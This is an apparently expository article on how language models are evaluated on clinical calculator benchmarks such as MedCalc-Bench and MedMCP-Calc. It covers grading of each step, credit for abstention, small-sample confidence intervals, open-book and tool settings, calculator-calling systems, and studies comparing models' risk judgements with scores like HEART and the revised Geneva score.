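A model can reach the right score by making two mistakes that cancel each other out. The 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes has a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 4. A model that gave her two points for age, as if she were 75, and omitted the point for female sex would also answer 4. It would pass even if grading required an exact match, but the same mistakes would make its score too high for a 72-year-old man with the same conditions and too low for a 76-year-old woman with them.

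Wang and colleagues found a similar case in the 57-year-old man with high blood sugar. His measured sodium was 127 and his glucose was 527 milligrams per deciliter. The formula in the question adds 0.024 × (glucose − 100), which gives 137.2. The model instead added 0.016 × glucose and got 135.4. The smaller factor lowers the result by 3.4, and forgetting to subtract 100 raises it by 1.6, so the error is only 1.3 percent. For a patient with a glucose of 300, both formulas add 4.8, so the two mistakes would cancel exactly and no tolerance band could expose them.

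To catch such errors, Wang and colleagues had a DeepSeek language model separately grade the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer. A reply counted as correct only if all four passed. Under this rule, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on their 940 cases fell from 62.7 to 43.6 percent.

The stricter decimal rule probably explains little of the drop. The prompts told the grading model to accept reasonable rounding, even to the nearest whole number, so it may not have applied the strict rule. Mistakes by the grading model could explain more. To test its reliability, two medical experts and two students graded 46 replies from five calculators. The table shows how often pairs of graders agreed.

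| Step | Expert and expert | Grading model and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Values from the note | 84.8% | 78.3% |
| Arithmetic | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| Final answer | 95.7% | 97.8% |

The grading model agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, except on the values taken from the note, which depend most on medical judgment. Each reply accounts for about two percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The experts were asked to review the model's verdicts after giving their own, and if they looked at those verdicts early, the measured agreement with the model may be too high.

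Requiring every step to pass also compounds the grading model's mistakes. If it wrongly failed 5 percent of correct steps, independently of one another, it would fail 14 percent of replies whose formula, values and arithmetic were all correct. If all the replies behind GPT-4o's 62.7 percent had been correct at every step, these mistakes alone would have lowered its score by 9 points, almost half of the drop to 43.6 percent. Some of the hidden errors are real, as the sodium case shows, but 43.6 percent may well be too low.

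The grading model was less reliable at naming the type of error. Its labels for arithmetic errors matched the experts' 74 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the students' labels. Khandekar and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort errors into types, checked 200 of its labels by hand, and found 89 percent correct.

They also counted only the earliest error in each reply. When GPT-4 saw a worked example before answering, the share of cases with the wrong rule or formula fell from 35 to 20 percent, while the share with an arithmetic error rose from 8 to 16 percent. Without the example, some replies had probably contained both kinds of error, but only the wrong formula was counted. The increase in arithmetic errors therefore probably doesn't mean that GPT-4 became worse at arithmetic.

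Krohn-Grimberghe recommends scoring parameter extraction and the final answer separately, and a benchmark builder can do this without a grading model. The model being tested returns the values it found along with its answer. A program compares those values with the stored ones, then runs the reference implementation on the model's values. If the output matches the model's answer, the model probably applied the rule correctly to the values it found. This check can't distinguish a wrong formula from wrong arithmetic, and it can miss mistakes in applying the rule that cancel out, but it always grades the same response the same way. If the model also had to return the points it gave for each criterion, the program would catch the error in the woman's stroke score. When the model also has to choose the calculator, that choice needs its own score, as in *MedMCP-Calc*.

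### Credit for abstention

Ye and colleagues give credit for abstaining when their recomputed label is "unknown", as it is in 66 of 887 cases. A model that always abstained would score only 7.4 percent, so simple accuracy works reasonably well on this test. It would fail on a test where half the cases were impossible to compute, because the same model would score 50 percent. Averaging the success rates on computable and uncomputable cases would not fix this, because that model would still score 50 percent.

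A better scheme gives one point for a correct answer or for abstaining when the score can't be computed, zero for abstaining when it can, and a penalty for a wrong number. The table applies this scheme to three hypothetical models on the 887 cases. The selective model gives the same 575 correct answers as the model that never abstains. It abstains on 50 of the 66 uncomputable cases and on 100 computable cases that it would have got wrong.

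| Model | Accuracy | Average score, penalty of 1 | Average score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 7.4% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Never abstains | 64.8% | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Selective | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.16 |

With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, always abstaining scores higher than never abstaining. That penalty may be right if nobody will check the answers, but it is too harsh if a doctor reviews each one. When the note is complete, a penalty of c means answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 75 percent for a penalty of 3. The prompt should state the penalty, since the model can't apply the right threshold without it.

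A model can abstain often without abstaining on the right cases. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports accuracy on medical questions with and without the option to abstain. Given that option and no worked examples, the smallest Qwen3 model from Alibaba abstained on 42 percent of questions, and its accuracy fell from 26 to 16 percent. If those figures count abstentions as wrong, the model was right on 28 percent of the questions it answered, so it chose which questions to answer little better than at random. A larger Qwen3 model abstained on 23 percent, and on the same assumption its accuracy on the rest was 48 percent, compared with 39 percent overall.

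*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), which compares language models with physicians as graders, also argues for deferring the cases a model is likely to get wrong while still handling most cases. A useful report therefore gives the model's abstention rates on uncomputable and computable cases separately, along with its accuracy when it answered.

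### Sampling error with twenty patients

MedCalc-Bench has at most 20 patients per calculator, too few to measure accuracy on one calculator precisely. If a model gets 18 of 20 right, the usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 77 to 103 percent, though accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. If the model gets all 20 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if its accuracy were known exactly.

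Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated results and found that its intervals are usually too narrow on small tests. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

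If a model is correct for 18 of 20 patients on one calculator, the Wilson interval for its accuracy is 70 to 97 percent. If it is correct for all 20, the interval is 84 to 100 percent, so it could still be wrong for one in seven patients.

Comparing two models on so few patients is even harder. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question, which removes the noise that comes from some questions being harder than others. If one model gets 18 right and another 15, they might differ on only five patients, with the first right on four and the second on one. Two equally good models would split five such patients at least that unevenly 38 percent of the time.

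Pooling all the calculators gives a larger sample, but the effective sample is smaller than the number of cases because a model that misremembers a formula may fail all 20 cases that use it. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on 1,100 cases from 55 calculators. If all the cases are independent, the margin of error is about 2.4 points. If the model always gets either all or none of a calculator's cases right, there are only 55 independent observations, and the margin is about 10.6 points. When generalizing to other calculators, the true margin is somewhere between the two.

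A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these statistics, warns that one model's results can vary between runs by more than the published gap between two models. Repeating the test averages out this variation but doesn't add patients, so five runs on 20 patients are not equivalent to one run on 100 patients.

### What to report

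An overall average can hide the results that matter most for risk prediction. In Khandekar and colleagues' original test, GPT-4's best average was 50.9 percent, but it scored 77.5 percent on physical measurements such as the corrected QT interval and only 33.8 percent on the risk calculators. Results for each calculator are more useful, even with wide intervals. An entry might look like this (the results are invented):

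| CHA2DS2-VASc, 2010 version | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct score, first run | 18 of 20 (95% interval 70–97%) |
| Direction of errors | 2 too low, 0 too high |
| Changed risk category | 1 of 20, from high to moderate |
| All inputs read correctly | 17 of 20 |
| Same score in all five runs | 16 of 20 |
| Abstained when a needed fact was missing | 3 of 5 |
| Abstained when the score was computable | 0 of 20 |

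In this example, the model got 18 scores right but read all the inputs correctly for only 17 patients, so one correct score came from misread inputs. Scores for four of the 20 patients also varied between repeat runs, so the score a doctor saw depended on the run.

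## Deciding what the model may look up

A model's score also depends on what it can use besides the patient's note. In a closed-book test, the model works from memory. In an open-book test, the prompt includes the formula or scoring rule. In a tool setting, the model may run code or call a calculator.

Suppose the question asks for the eGFR of a 53-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.0 milligrams per deciliter, by the 2021 CKD-EPI equation. The calculation is

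142 × (1.0 / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^53 = 90.0

In a closed-book test, the model must recall four constants, find the man's age, sex and creatinine in the note, and raise two numbers to awkward powers. Each kind of help removes part of this work.

| The model gets the note, the question and | Remembers the rule | Finds the values | Does the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else (closed-book) | yes | yes | yes |
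| the rule (open-book) | no | yes | yes |
| a way to run code | yes | yes | no |
| a working calculator | no | yes | no |

The last two rows both allow tools, but they test different abilities, because code does the arithmetic while a calculator also supplies the rule. A score reported only as "with tools" is therefore hard to interpret.

With web search, the model can find the rule if it searches for it and picks the right version. It may also find the answer key, since MedCalc-Bench is public. Anthropic guards against this on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by blocking certain websites. A second model then flags transcripts in which the first seems to have found answers online, and staff mark the confirmed cases wrong. A calculator test that allows web search needs similar precautions.

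### Scores since 2024

Results from two models show how much the setting matters. Khandekar and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the original MedCalc-Bench in 2024. Yang Zhong and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-8B on MedCalc-Bench Verified in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (October 2026). The figure for GPT-4 with Python comes from Krohn-Grimberghe's compilation of published results.

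| What the model did or received | GPT-4, original test | Qwen3-8B, Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 20.8% | 14.0% |
| Reasoned step by step first | 37.9% | 31.5% |
| Reasoned and ran Python | 48.5% | not reported |
| Reasoned after seeing a worked example | 50.9% | 62.7% |
| Trained on the benchmark's training cases | not reported | 69.5% |
| Passed its values to a calculator program | not reported | 86.7% |

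The two columns use different test cases, so they don't show which model is better. In the second column, though, the same small model goes from 14 to 87 percent on the same 1,100 cases.

The worked example applied the same calculator to another patient, which showed the model how the rule is used. A test with such an example is therefore partly open-book, although many papers group it with closed-book tests. GPT-4 needed this help in 2024, since more than half of its errors without an example came from using the wrong rule or formula. Even with an example, it did much worse on the risk calculators than on the test as a whole.

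Published scores since then have come from a mixture of settings and dataset versions.

| Model | Reported | Test version | Help given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | original | worked example | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | by early 2026 | Verified | none | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | not stated | Python | 61.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | early 2026 | Verified, partly corrected | the rule, with Python available | 81.5% |
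| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Verified | Python | 85.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | Verified | Python | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with programs by GPT-5.5 | October 2026 | Verified | calculator programs | 86.7% |

GPT-4 scores well above Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model, in this table, most likely because GPT-4's prompt included a worked example. Gemini's 34.8 percent comes from Stanford's MedHELM leaderboard, which gave its models only the note and the question.

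A change of dataset could explain most of the 25 points that Anthropic's models appear to gain in a month in the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18 points when Ye and colleagues moved it from the original test to version 1.2, and the 61.3 percent that R&D World reported for Claude Opus 4.5 probably comes from a different dataset than the Sonnet 4.6 result. The settings were similar, since the Sonnet 4.6 result used Python and Anthropic says it also allowed Opus 4.5 Python, with up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning.

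Krohn-Grimberghe warns that the results in his list aren't directly comparable, but he ranks them and says his own open-book scores surpass them all. A small model is second on the list, at 71.4 percent. Ye and colleagues graded that model against their recomputed answers on 887 cases, though his list gives 1,047.

The February 2026 results are the most useful guide to what frontier models can do on this test. Anthropic averaged five runs for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored one percentage point higher than Claude Opus 4.6, or 11 cases in 1,100, which may well be chance. Anthropic has since released stronger models, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, doesn't list MedCalc-Bench. It covers healthcare with HealthBench, which mostly tests conversations with patients, and a professional version of it. The 86 percent may therefore understate what current models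 can do.

*Medmarks* tested 61 models in 2026 and found a mean score of 43.9 percent on MedCalc-Bench without tools. Many of the models were small, so this average is less informative about frontier models.

### What happened when the prompt included the rule

Krohn-Grimberghe measured how much a model improves when given the rule. He ran GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, on all 1,100 cases in MedCalc-Bench Verified, and its successor, GLM-4.7, on 275 of them, five for each calculator.

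| Prompt | GLM-4.6V | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Note and question | 51.9% | 36.0% |
| The same, plus the rule | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| The same, plus the rule and reading instructions | 82.0% | 84.0% |

The reading instructions told the model to list the patient's hospital visits in order and take values from the first emergency or inpatient visit. These instructions made almost no difference. GLM-4.6V got six more cases right with them, and GLM-4.7 got four fewer.

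Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that MedCalc-Bench mainly tests whether a model remembers formulas and does arithmetic precisely. He attributes about 30 percentage points of its difficulty to remembering formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and only 3 to 5 to finding the right values in the note, which he considers the part closest to clinical reasoning.

The gain from supplying the rule is far too large to be chance, but I would not read the 30 points as a measure of memory alone. The baseline wasn't a clean closed-book test because both models could run Python, although the prompt didn't tell them to. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V used Python with no mention of it in the output, which would explain why it beat its successor, GLM-4.7, by 16 points. GLM-4.7 gained 49.5 points from the rule, so the estimate depends heavily on which model he uses.

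The open-book prompt also contained more than a formula. Its rules came from the MedCalc-Bench code that defines the answer key, so they specified which version and cut-offs the key uses. A model that could calculate MELD 3.0 perfectly would still have benefited from being told that a question required MELD-Na. The prompt also listed every input and instructed the model to write each one down with its unit, which the baseline prompt did not. However, Krohn-Grimberghe discovered late in the project that he had left out guidance on converting units, which may have lowered the open-book scores.

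His figure for arithmetic is weaker still, because it comes from the gap between the GLM models and the stronger GPT-5.2 when both had the rule. GPT-5.2 is probably better at reading notes as well as at arithmetic, and Krohn-Grimberghe says that GLM-4.6V's remaining errors were mostly a mixture of misreading and bad arithmetic. In his example of an arithmetic error, GLM-4.7 calculated 0.9938^53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. For the 53-year-old man above, that raises the eGFR from 90.0 to 90.7, well within a 5 percent tolerance band, so it would fail a case only if other errors added to it.

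The 30-point figure doesn't apply to every model either. If every model lost 30 points when it had to remember the rules, none could score above 70 percent without being given them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2 percent with Python, and Anthropic doesn't mention supplying the rules in its description of the test. The test's answer key wasn't identical to Krohn-Grimberghe's, but that is unlikely to account for the 16 points above 70 percent.

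### The estimated ceiling of 95 to 97 percent

Krohn-Grimberghe also estimated the best score a model could get on the test. GLM-4.6V answered 902 cases correctly when given the rule and reading instructions, and GPT-5.2, which also had web search and tools, solved 140 of the rest. Together they solved 1,042 of the 1,100 cases, or 94.7 percent. If the 29 failures he didn't attribute to GPT-5.2 are also counted as correct, the figure rises to 97.4 percent.

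GPT-5.2 never attempted the 902 cases that GLM-4.6V got right, and the estimate assumes it would have solved them all. Krohn-Grimberghe calls this assumption reasonable for a stronger model but also lists it as a limitation. If GPT-5.2 had failed 5 percent of those cases, the lower figure would be 90.6 percent.

Rerunning only the failures also means the combined score can never go down. Even GLM-4.6V would probably have corrected some of its own 198 failures on a second attempt, because a model's answers vary between runs. A fair estimate would need one model to answer all 1,100 cases.

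"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for the result, because the remaining 2.6 percent are GPT-5.2's own mistakes, and a better model might solve those cases too.

### Should a model have to remember the rule?

Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the test should give the model the scoring rule by default. Physicians always have a calculator at hand, so none of them memorizes APACHE II, an intensive-care score with a long table of cut-offs. A doctor can be competent without being able to recite it, but copying the wrong laboratory value from a chart is a real mistake. On this view, closed-book tests penalize models for lacking knowledge they don't need.

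One argument for testing models without a scoring table is that people ask chatbots medical questions without pasting one in. *Medmarks* notes that clinicians already use public chatbots such as ChatGPT, as well as models built into their record systems. If the chatbot recalls a cut-off incorrectly, the user gets a wrong score that looks right. The users best placed to notice are those who check the score on MDCalc, which they could have used instead of the chatbot.

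Khandekar and colleagues take a middle position, that doing well on such a test is necessary for clinical use but not sufficient. It is hard to dispute that the test is not sufficient, but whether it is necessary seems to depend on the system. The requirement seems right for a chatbot that works from memory, but too strong for hospital software that extracts the values and passes them to a checked calculator, because that software can be safe even if its language model has never learned the formula.

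A model that can look up a scoring rule won't necessarily do so. The models in *MedMCP-Calc* could search the web for scoring rules and guidelines while working through clinical tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 searched about once in every 12 tasks and GPT-5 about once in every four, even though a typical task involved several calculators, so they mostly worked from memory. Newer models may search more than these 2025 models did, but this is a good reason to keep measuring recall even for models with web access.

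The two sides disagree less once the test has a stated purpose. A developer of a public chatbot needs to know what happens when a user supplies only the patient's details and the chatbot has its usual tools. A hospital that will supply the calculator needs the open-book or tool result. Testing the same cases in both settings is more informative than using either alone. If a model gets 10 of 20 patients right from memory and 19 with the rule, supplying the rule solves most of the problem. If it gets only 11 with the rule, the trouble is probably in how it reads the notes.

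### Systems that use calculators

Several groups have built systems in which the language model calls a program to do the calculation. Goodell and colleagues connected ChatGPT to OpenMedCalc, a set of clinical calculators that other software can call. In 2025 they reported that both general-purpose tools and purpose-built calculators improved the models' medical calculations. AgentMD uses language models to write the calculators as well as to run them. Its library holds 2,164 calculators, so checking the code by hand would be an enormous job. MedCalc-Bench has only 55, and their code contained more than 20 errors.

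Zhong and colleagues also had a model write the programs. Their system first looks up a calculator's rule on sites such as MDCalc and turns it into a list of inputs, formulas and conditions. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then writes a Python program for the rule. The system runs the program on eight cases from MedCalc-Bench's training set and compares the results with the reference answers. If any are wrong, the system gives GPT-5.5 the expected and actual results, and GPT-5.5 revises the program, up to four times. For each new patient, a specially trained copy of Qwen3-8B extracts the values from the note and the stored program does the calculation.

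The full system scored 86.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues then removed or changed one part at a time.

| Version of the system | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B without special training | 83.7% |
| No list of inputs or worked examples for Qwen3-8B | 79.2% |
| Programs written without looking up the rule or revising | 73.3% |
| No programs; the trained Qwen3-8B answers directly | 69.5% |

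In the second row, an ordinary copy of a small model, given good calculators and a few examples, came within three points of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Python. A high score in this setting reflects the calculators more than the model's medical knowledge.

The researchers also tested the programs separately by giving them the correct inputs. Programs that GPT-5.5 wrote without looking up the rule matched the reference answer in 74.5 percent of cases, compared with 94.9 percent with lookup and revision.

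The quarter of calculations that GPT-5.5 got wrong on its first attempt were not necessarily medical errors. The revision step compares each program with MedCalc-Bench's own answers, so it fits the program to the benchmark's conventions for rounding, dates and output as well as to the rule. It can also fit the program to the benchmark's mistakes. If most of the eight reference answers leave out a point that the published score includes, a revision that removes the point from the program will count as an improvement. Zhong and colleagues didn't test lookup and revision separately, so their results don't show how much of the 20-point gain came from getting the medicine right.

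One of their examples contains both kinds of problem. A patient takes 162.935 milligrams of hydrocortisone, and the question asks for the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, a stronger steroid. GPT-5.5's program searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the first word is part of the second, it treated the drug as cortisone and returned 4.89 milligrams. The reference answer is 6.029, but the usual equivalence of 20 milligrams of hydrocortisone to 0.75 milligrams of dexamethasone gives 6.11. The reference program appears to have cut the conversion factor from 0.0375 to 0.037 before multiplying, and Krohn-Grimberghe's audit lists a rounding fault in this calculator. The difference between 6.029 and 6.11 is too small to matter here, but revising a correct program to match the reference answer would move its result away from the correct dose.

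The eight test cases for each calculator didn't expose the name-matching bug. Zhong and colleagues chose the cases at random and acknowledge that they may not cover every branch or cut-off.

Of the full system's 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a misread value and 66 came from the programs or their output. Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5 percent of individual values correctly, but the calculators need about six inputs each, so if the errors fell at random, only about 86 percent of patients would have every input right.

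The misread values were concentrated in scores that require clinical judgment, such as the Wells criteria, the Charlson index and HEART. In one HEART case, a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure takes atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. The reference answer treats the prescription as evidence of high cholesterol, a third risk factor, and gives him 5 points. Qwen3-8B didn't, and gave him 4. A better calculator can't resolve this disagreement over how to read the prescription. Zhong and colleagues call the model's answer an extraction error, but doctors often prescribe statins to people with diabetes whatever their cholesterol level, so a careful reader might also have answered 4.

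The system has also been tested only on new patients for the 55 calculators that its programs cover. Its accuracy is unknown for any calculator where it has no reference answers to check against.

### When the model has to choose the calculator

So far we have assumed that the question names the calculator. A doctor or patient may instead describe a problem, and the model then has to decide which calculator applies.

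Wan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, tested the choice of calculator by itself. They found published case reports that used one of 35 popular MDCalc calculators, and cut each report off just before the calculator's name appeared. In one report, a 55-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with general weakness, and the next step was a Wells score for pulmonary embolism. The resulting test, MedQA-Calc, has 1,009 multiple-choice questions. Each offers four calculators and "None of the above", which is the right answer a fifth of the time.

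OpenAI's o1, the best of the nine models, got 75.4 percent of all the questions right, and 66 percent on a subset of 100. Two medical trainees answered the same 100 without looking anything up and scored 90 and 69 percent, an average of 79.5. o1 was therefore clearly worse than one trainee and about as good as the other. Two people are too few to represent trainees in general, and o1 dates from 2024.

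The answer key is also open to question, since the correct answer is whichever calculator was used in the original report. Wan and colleagues removed close alternatives from the options, so no question offers both CURB-65 and another pneumonia score. This makes the grading fairer but leaves out some of the hardest choices a doctor faces. Even so, when they sorted the best models' errors, some were answers that might also be appropriate. Those and answers with no explanation to judge made up about 44 percent of the errors. About 49 percent were failures to understand the case, and 7 percent were mistakes about the calculators.

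*MedMCP-Calc* is much closer to a doctor's daily work. Each of its 118 tasks starts with a vague request about a patient in a simulated hospital database. For a patient with chest pain, the model might need NEWS2 to check whether the patient is stable, HEART to judge the risk of a cardiac event, GRACE to estimate the risk of death, and a fourth score for the risks of an imaging procedure. The model has to pick the calculators, query the database for the inputs, and calculate each result. It can use web search and Python.

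| Model | Required calculators chosen | Required data found | Calculators with correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5 | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 55.5% | 26.5% |

These are averages across tasks. The last column is low partly because a correct result requires a suitable calculator, the right data and the right rule, so errors accumulate. The low figure doesn't mean that Claude Opus 4.5 gets two-thirds of its arithmetic wrong.

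*MedMCP-Calc* attributes much of the shortfall to models' underuse of tools, and introduces its own models, called CalcMate, trained to look up references and run code at every step. After training, the smaller one went from almost no web searches to about eight per task, and its share of correct results rose from 3 to 15 percent. Its training also covered planning, so the gain isn't due to tools alone. The larger CalcMate also searched about eight times per task but reached only 20 percent, well below Claude Opus 4.5, which hardly searched at all. Running code doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a model must also know what to calculate and where to find the data. Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, ran Python more than three times per task and got 1 percent of results right, while GPT-5 rarely ran it and got 27 percent.

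The low scores may also partly reflect a strict answer key. GPT-5 drafted the sequence of calculators for each scenario, and people reviewed it. A doctor who could see that the patient with chest pain was stable might skip NEWS2 and go straight to HEART, but a model that did so would miss a quarter of the required calculators. MedCalc-Pro's open-ended questions have the same problem. Test builders can reduce it by asking several physicians to list every acceptable calculator for each case before testing any model.

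## Testing whether a model's own risk judgement follows the calculator

A doctor or patient can also ask how likely a lung clot is without asking for a score. The model may then add up points, apply a partly recalled rule or give an overall impression. Such a question has no single correct reference answer, but the model's ratings can still be compared with a calculator's score. If the model is given only the facts that go into the score, the comparison shows how it weighs those facts.

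### ChatGPT and chest pain in 2023

Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, tested whether ChatGPT-4's risk judgements follow TIMI and HEART, two scores that estimate the risk of serious heart trouble. They generated 10,000 patients from the seven yes-or-no findings in TIMI and another 10,000 from the five items in HEART. In five separate sessions, they uploaded the same patient data to ChatGPT-4 and asked it to rate each patient, then to state the weight it had given each finding.

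On average, ChatGPT's ratings correlated closely with the scores, at 0.90 for TIMI and 0.93 for HEART. But its rating for an individual patient differed from the TIMI score in 45 percent of cases and from the HEART score in 48 percent. Of the 2,405 patients it rated low risk on the HEART scale, 581 were at moderate or high risk according to their actual HEART scores.

Some of this divergence isn't random, although Heston and Lewis describe it as random. TIMI gives one point for every finding, while ChatGPT chose unequal weights and changed them between sessions. The table shows ChatGPT's stated weights applied to two patients who each have a TIMI score of 3.

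| Findings | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known coronary disease, electrocardiogram changes, raised cardiac marker | 3.85 | 3.50 | 3.15 | 4.20 | 3.15 |
| Age 65 or over, recent aspirin use, repeated severe angina | 2.10 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1.75 | 2.45 |

The gap between the two patients reflects a choice of weights, which may be reasonable because equal points are a simplification. But the variation along each row is an inconsistency, because the patient stayed the same. Each session probably applied one formula to the whole file, so the study compares five formulas rather than 50,000 separate judgments.

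ChatGPT was less consistent when Heston and Lewis described patients by 44 facts from the history and examination instead of a score's short list of findings. Among patients with an average rating of 4 out of 10, its ratings in single sessions ranged from 2 to 9. In three of the five sessions, being married raised the risk exactly as much as having low blood oxygen.

### All 384 patients of the revised Geneva score

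In 2026, Heston and Hwang ran a stricter version of this test on a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. They measured it against the revised Geneva score for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. *Prediction of Pulmonary Embolism in the Emergency Department* (Le Gal, 2006) derived the score's points from a regression on emergency patients.

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Age over 65 | 1 |
| Earlier clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 3 |
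| Surgery or fracture within a month | 2 |
| Active cancer | 2 |
| Pain in one leg | 3 |
| Coughing up blood | 2 |
| Pain on pressing the deep leg veins, with swelling of one leg | 4 |
| Heart rate of 75 to 94 | 3 |
| Heart rate of 95 or more | 5 |

The seven yes-or-no findings and three heart-rate bands (a rate below 75 gets no points) give the 384 possible patients. A total of 0 to 3 points is low risk, 4 to 10 is intermediate and 11 or more is high. Among the patients Le Gal used for validation, 8 percent of the low-risk group, 28 percent of the intermediate group and 74 percent of the high-risk group had an embolism.

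Heston and Hwang first listed the score's findings, without naming the score, and asked Claude to give each one a weight. Claude gave the exact published points in all 20 replies, ten of which were to a reworded list in a different order. Heston and Hwang didn't ask for the cut-offs.

Heston and Hwang then described each of the 384 patients in a separate prompt and asked for one word: low, intermediate or high. One wording stated whether each finding was present or absent. The other listed only the findings that were present and added that anything unlisted was absent. The two wordings contain the same information. They ran each wording twice, and the table averages the two runs.

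| Category by the score | Patients | Agreement, absent findings listed | Agreement, only present findings listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 100% | 95% |
| Intermediate | 156 | 38% | 62% |
| High | 217 | 42% | 61% |
| All | 384 | 42% | 63% |

Weighted kappa was 0.31 with absent findings listed and 0.54 without them. The overall percentages depend on the unusual mix of patients. A model that always answered "high" would have agreed with the score for 57 percent of patients, which is higher than Claude's rate with the first wording.

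When the prompt listed absent findings as well as present ones, Claude disagreed with the score 448 times over the two runs, and its category was too low in 447 of those cases. It called about 24 percent of the high-risk patients low risk, compared with 1.4 percent when the prompt listed only present findings. These two-category errors could change a patient's care, because MDCalc advises an immediate CT scan for a high score, while a normal blood test can end the investigation after a low one.

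Claude sometimes ignored the one-word instruction and showed its working, which gives a clue to what went wrong. It named a Geneva score in 91 percent of these replies. When it named only a Geneva score and gave a total, the total was right in 104 of 197 replies where absent findings were listed and 89 of 97 where they were not. A wrong total under a named rule is hard to defend as a difference of medical opinion. But 17 of the 101 wrong totals matched a simplified Geneva score. *Simplification of the revised Geneva score* (2008) introduced that version because unequal weights can lead to miscalculation in an emergency.

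The other 1,242 replies had no total to check, and the replies that broke the instruction by including one may not be typical. Asking for one word also discourages a model from working through the points. A third condition, in which Claude had to write out the sum before answering, would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the format.

Heston and Hwang think the list of absent findings is the most likely cause of the wording effect. The comparison between wordings supports this, although the prompts also differed in length, and Heston and Hwang wrote the second prompt after seeing the errors from the first. Their other evidence is weaker. In pairs of patients with the same total, the one with more absent findings tended to get the lower category, by 1,099 pairs to 673 in the first run. But that patient must have reached the total through fewer findings worth more points, so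 Claude may have been counting the findings present instead of adding their points. The imbalance was even greater when the prompt didn't list absent findings, at 1,074 pairs to 459.

### Changing one finding

Comparing two patients who differ in one finding tests more directly how a model weighs that finding. A 72-year-old with a heart rate of 104 who had surgery within the past month scores 1 + 5 + 2 = 8, which is intermediate. An otherwise identical patient who has also had an earlier clot scores 11, which is high.

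| Answer without the earlier clot | Answer with it | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | High | The model follows the score |
| Low | Intermediate | The direction is right, but the cut-offs or the rule may differ |
| Intermediate | Intermediate | The change may be too small to cross a cut-off |
| High | Intermediate | The direction is wrong, unless chance explains it |

Heston and Hwang checked for the last kind of error in all 12,738 pairs where one patient had all of the other's findings and a heart rate at least as high. Claude gave the patient with more risk factors a lower risk category in 2 to 3 percent of pairs. No set of positive weights can produce that result, though random variation between replies can. The rate may overstate Claude's reliability, because most pairs differ in several ways, which makes them easier to rank. Only 1,600 differ by a single finding or a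 single step in heart rate.

The builder should ask the model for probabilities, because categories are too coarse to show whether its estimate moved by an appropriate amount. The calculator must then supply a probability for each patient. Le Gal's percentages aren't specific enough, because 28 percent is an average over everyone with 4 to 10 points, and a patient with 8 is probably at higher risk than that.

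The changes are easiest to compare on the log-odds scale used in logistic regression:

effect of a finding = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₀ is the estimate without the finding and p₁ the estimate with it. Suppose the finding raises a calculator's estimate from 1 to 3 percent and a model's from 5 to 7 percent. Both rise by two percentage points, but the effects on the log-odds are 1.12 and 0.36. The calculator roughly triples the odds, while the model raises them by less than half.

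*Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* (Cristofor, Onicescu et al., 2026) used this scale to compare eight chatbots with a validated calculator for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. The study started from one low-risk pregnancy and changed one factor at a time, which gave 129 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the calculator on whether a predictor raises or lowers risk for 20 of 22 predictors, Claude for 18, and Mistral's model for 11, which is no better than guessing.

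The models matched the sizes of the calculator's effects less closely. Differences in Claude's effects accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the calculator's, the best result of the eight models. Google's Gemini gave almost no weight to average blood pressure, the calculator's strongest predictor. Cristofor and colleagues asked about each case only once, so chance could have reversed the sign of a weak effect. Their design also can't show how a model combines several risk factors, since each case changes only one factor.

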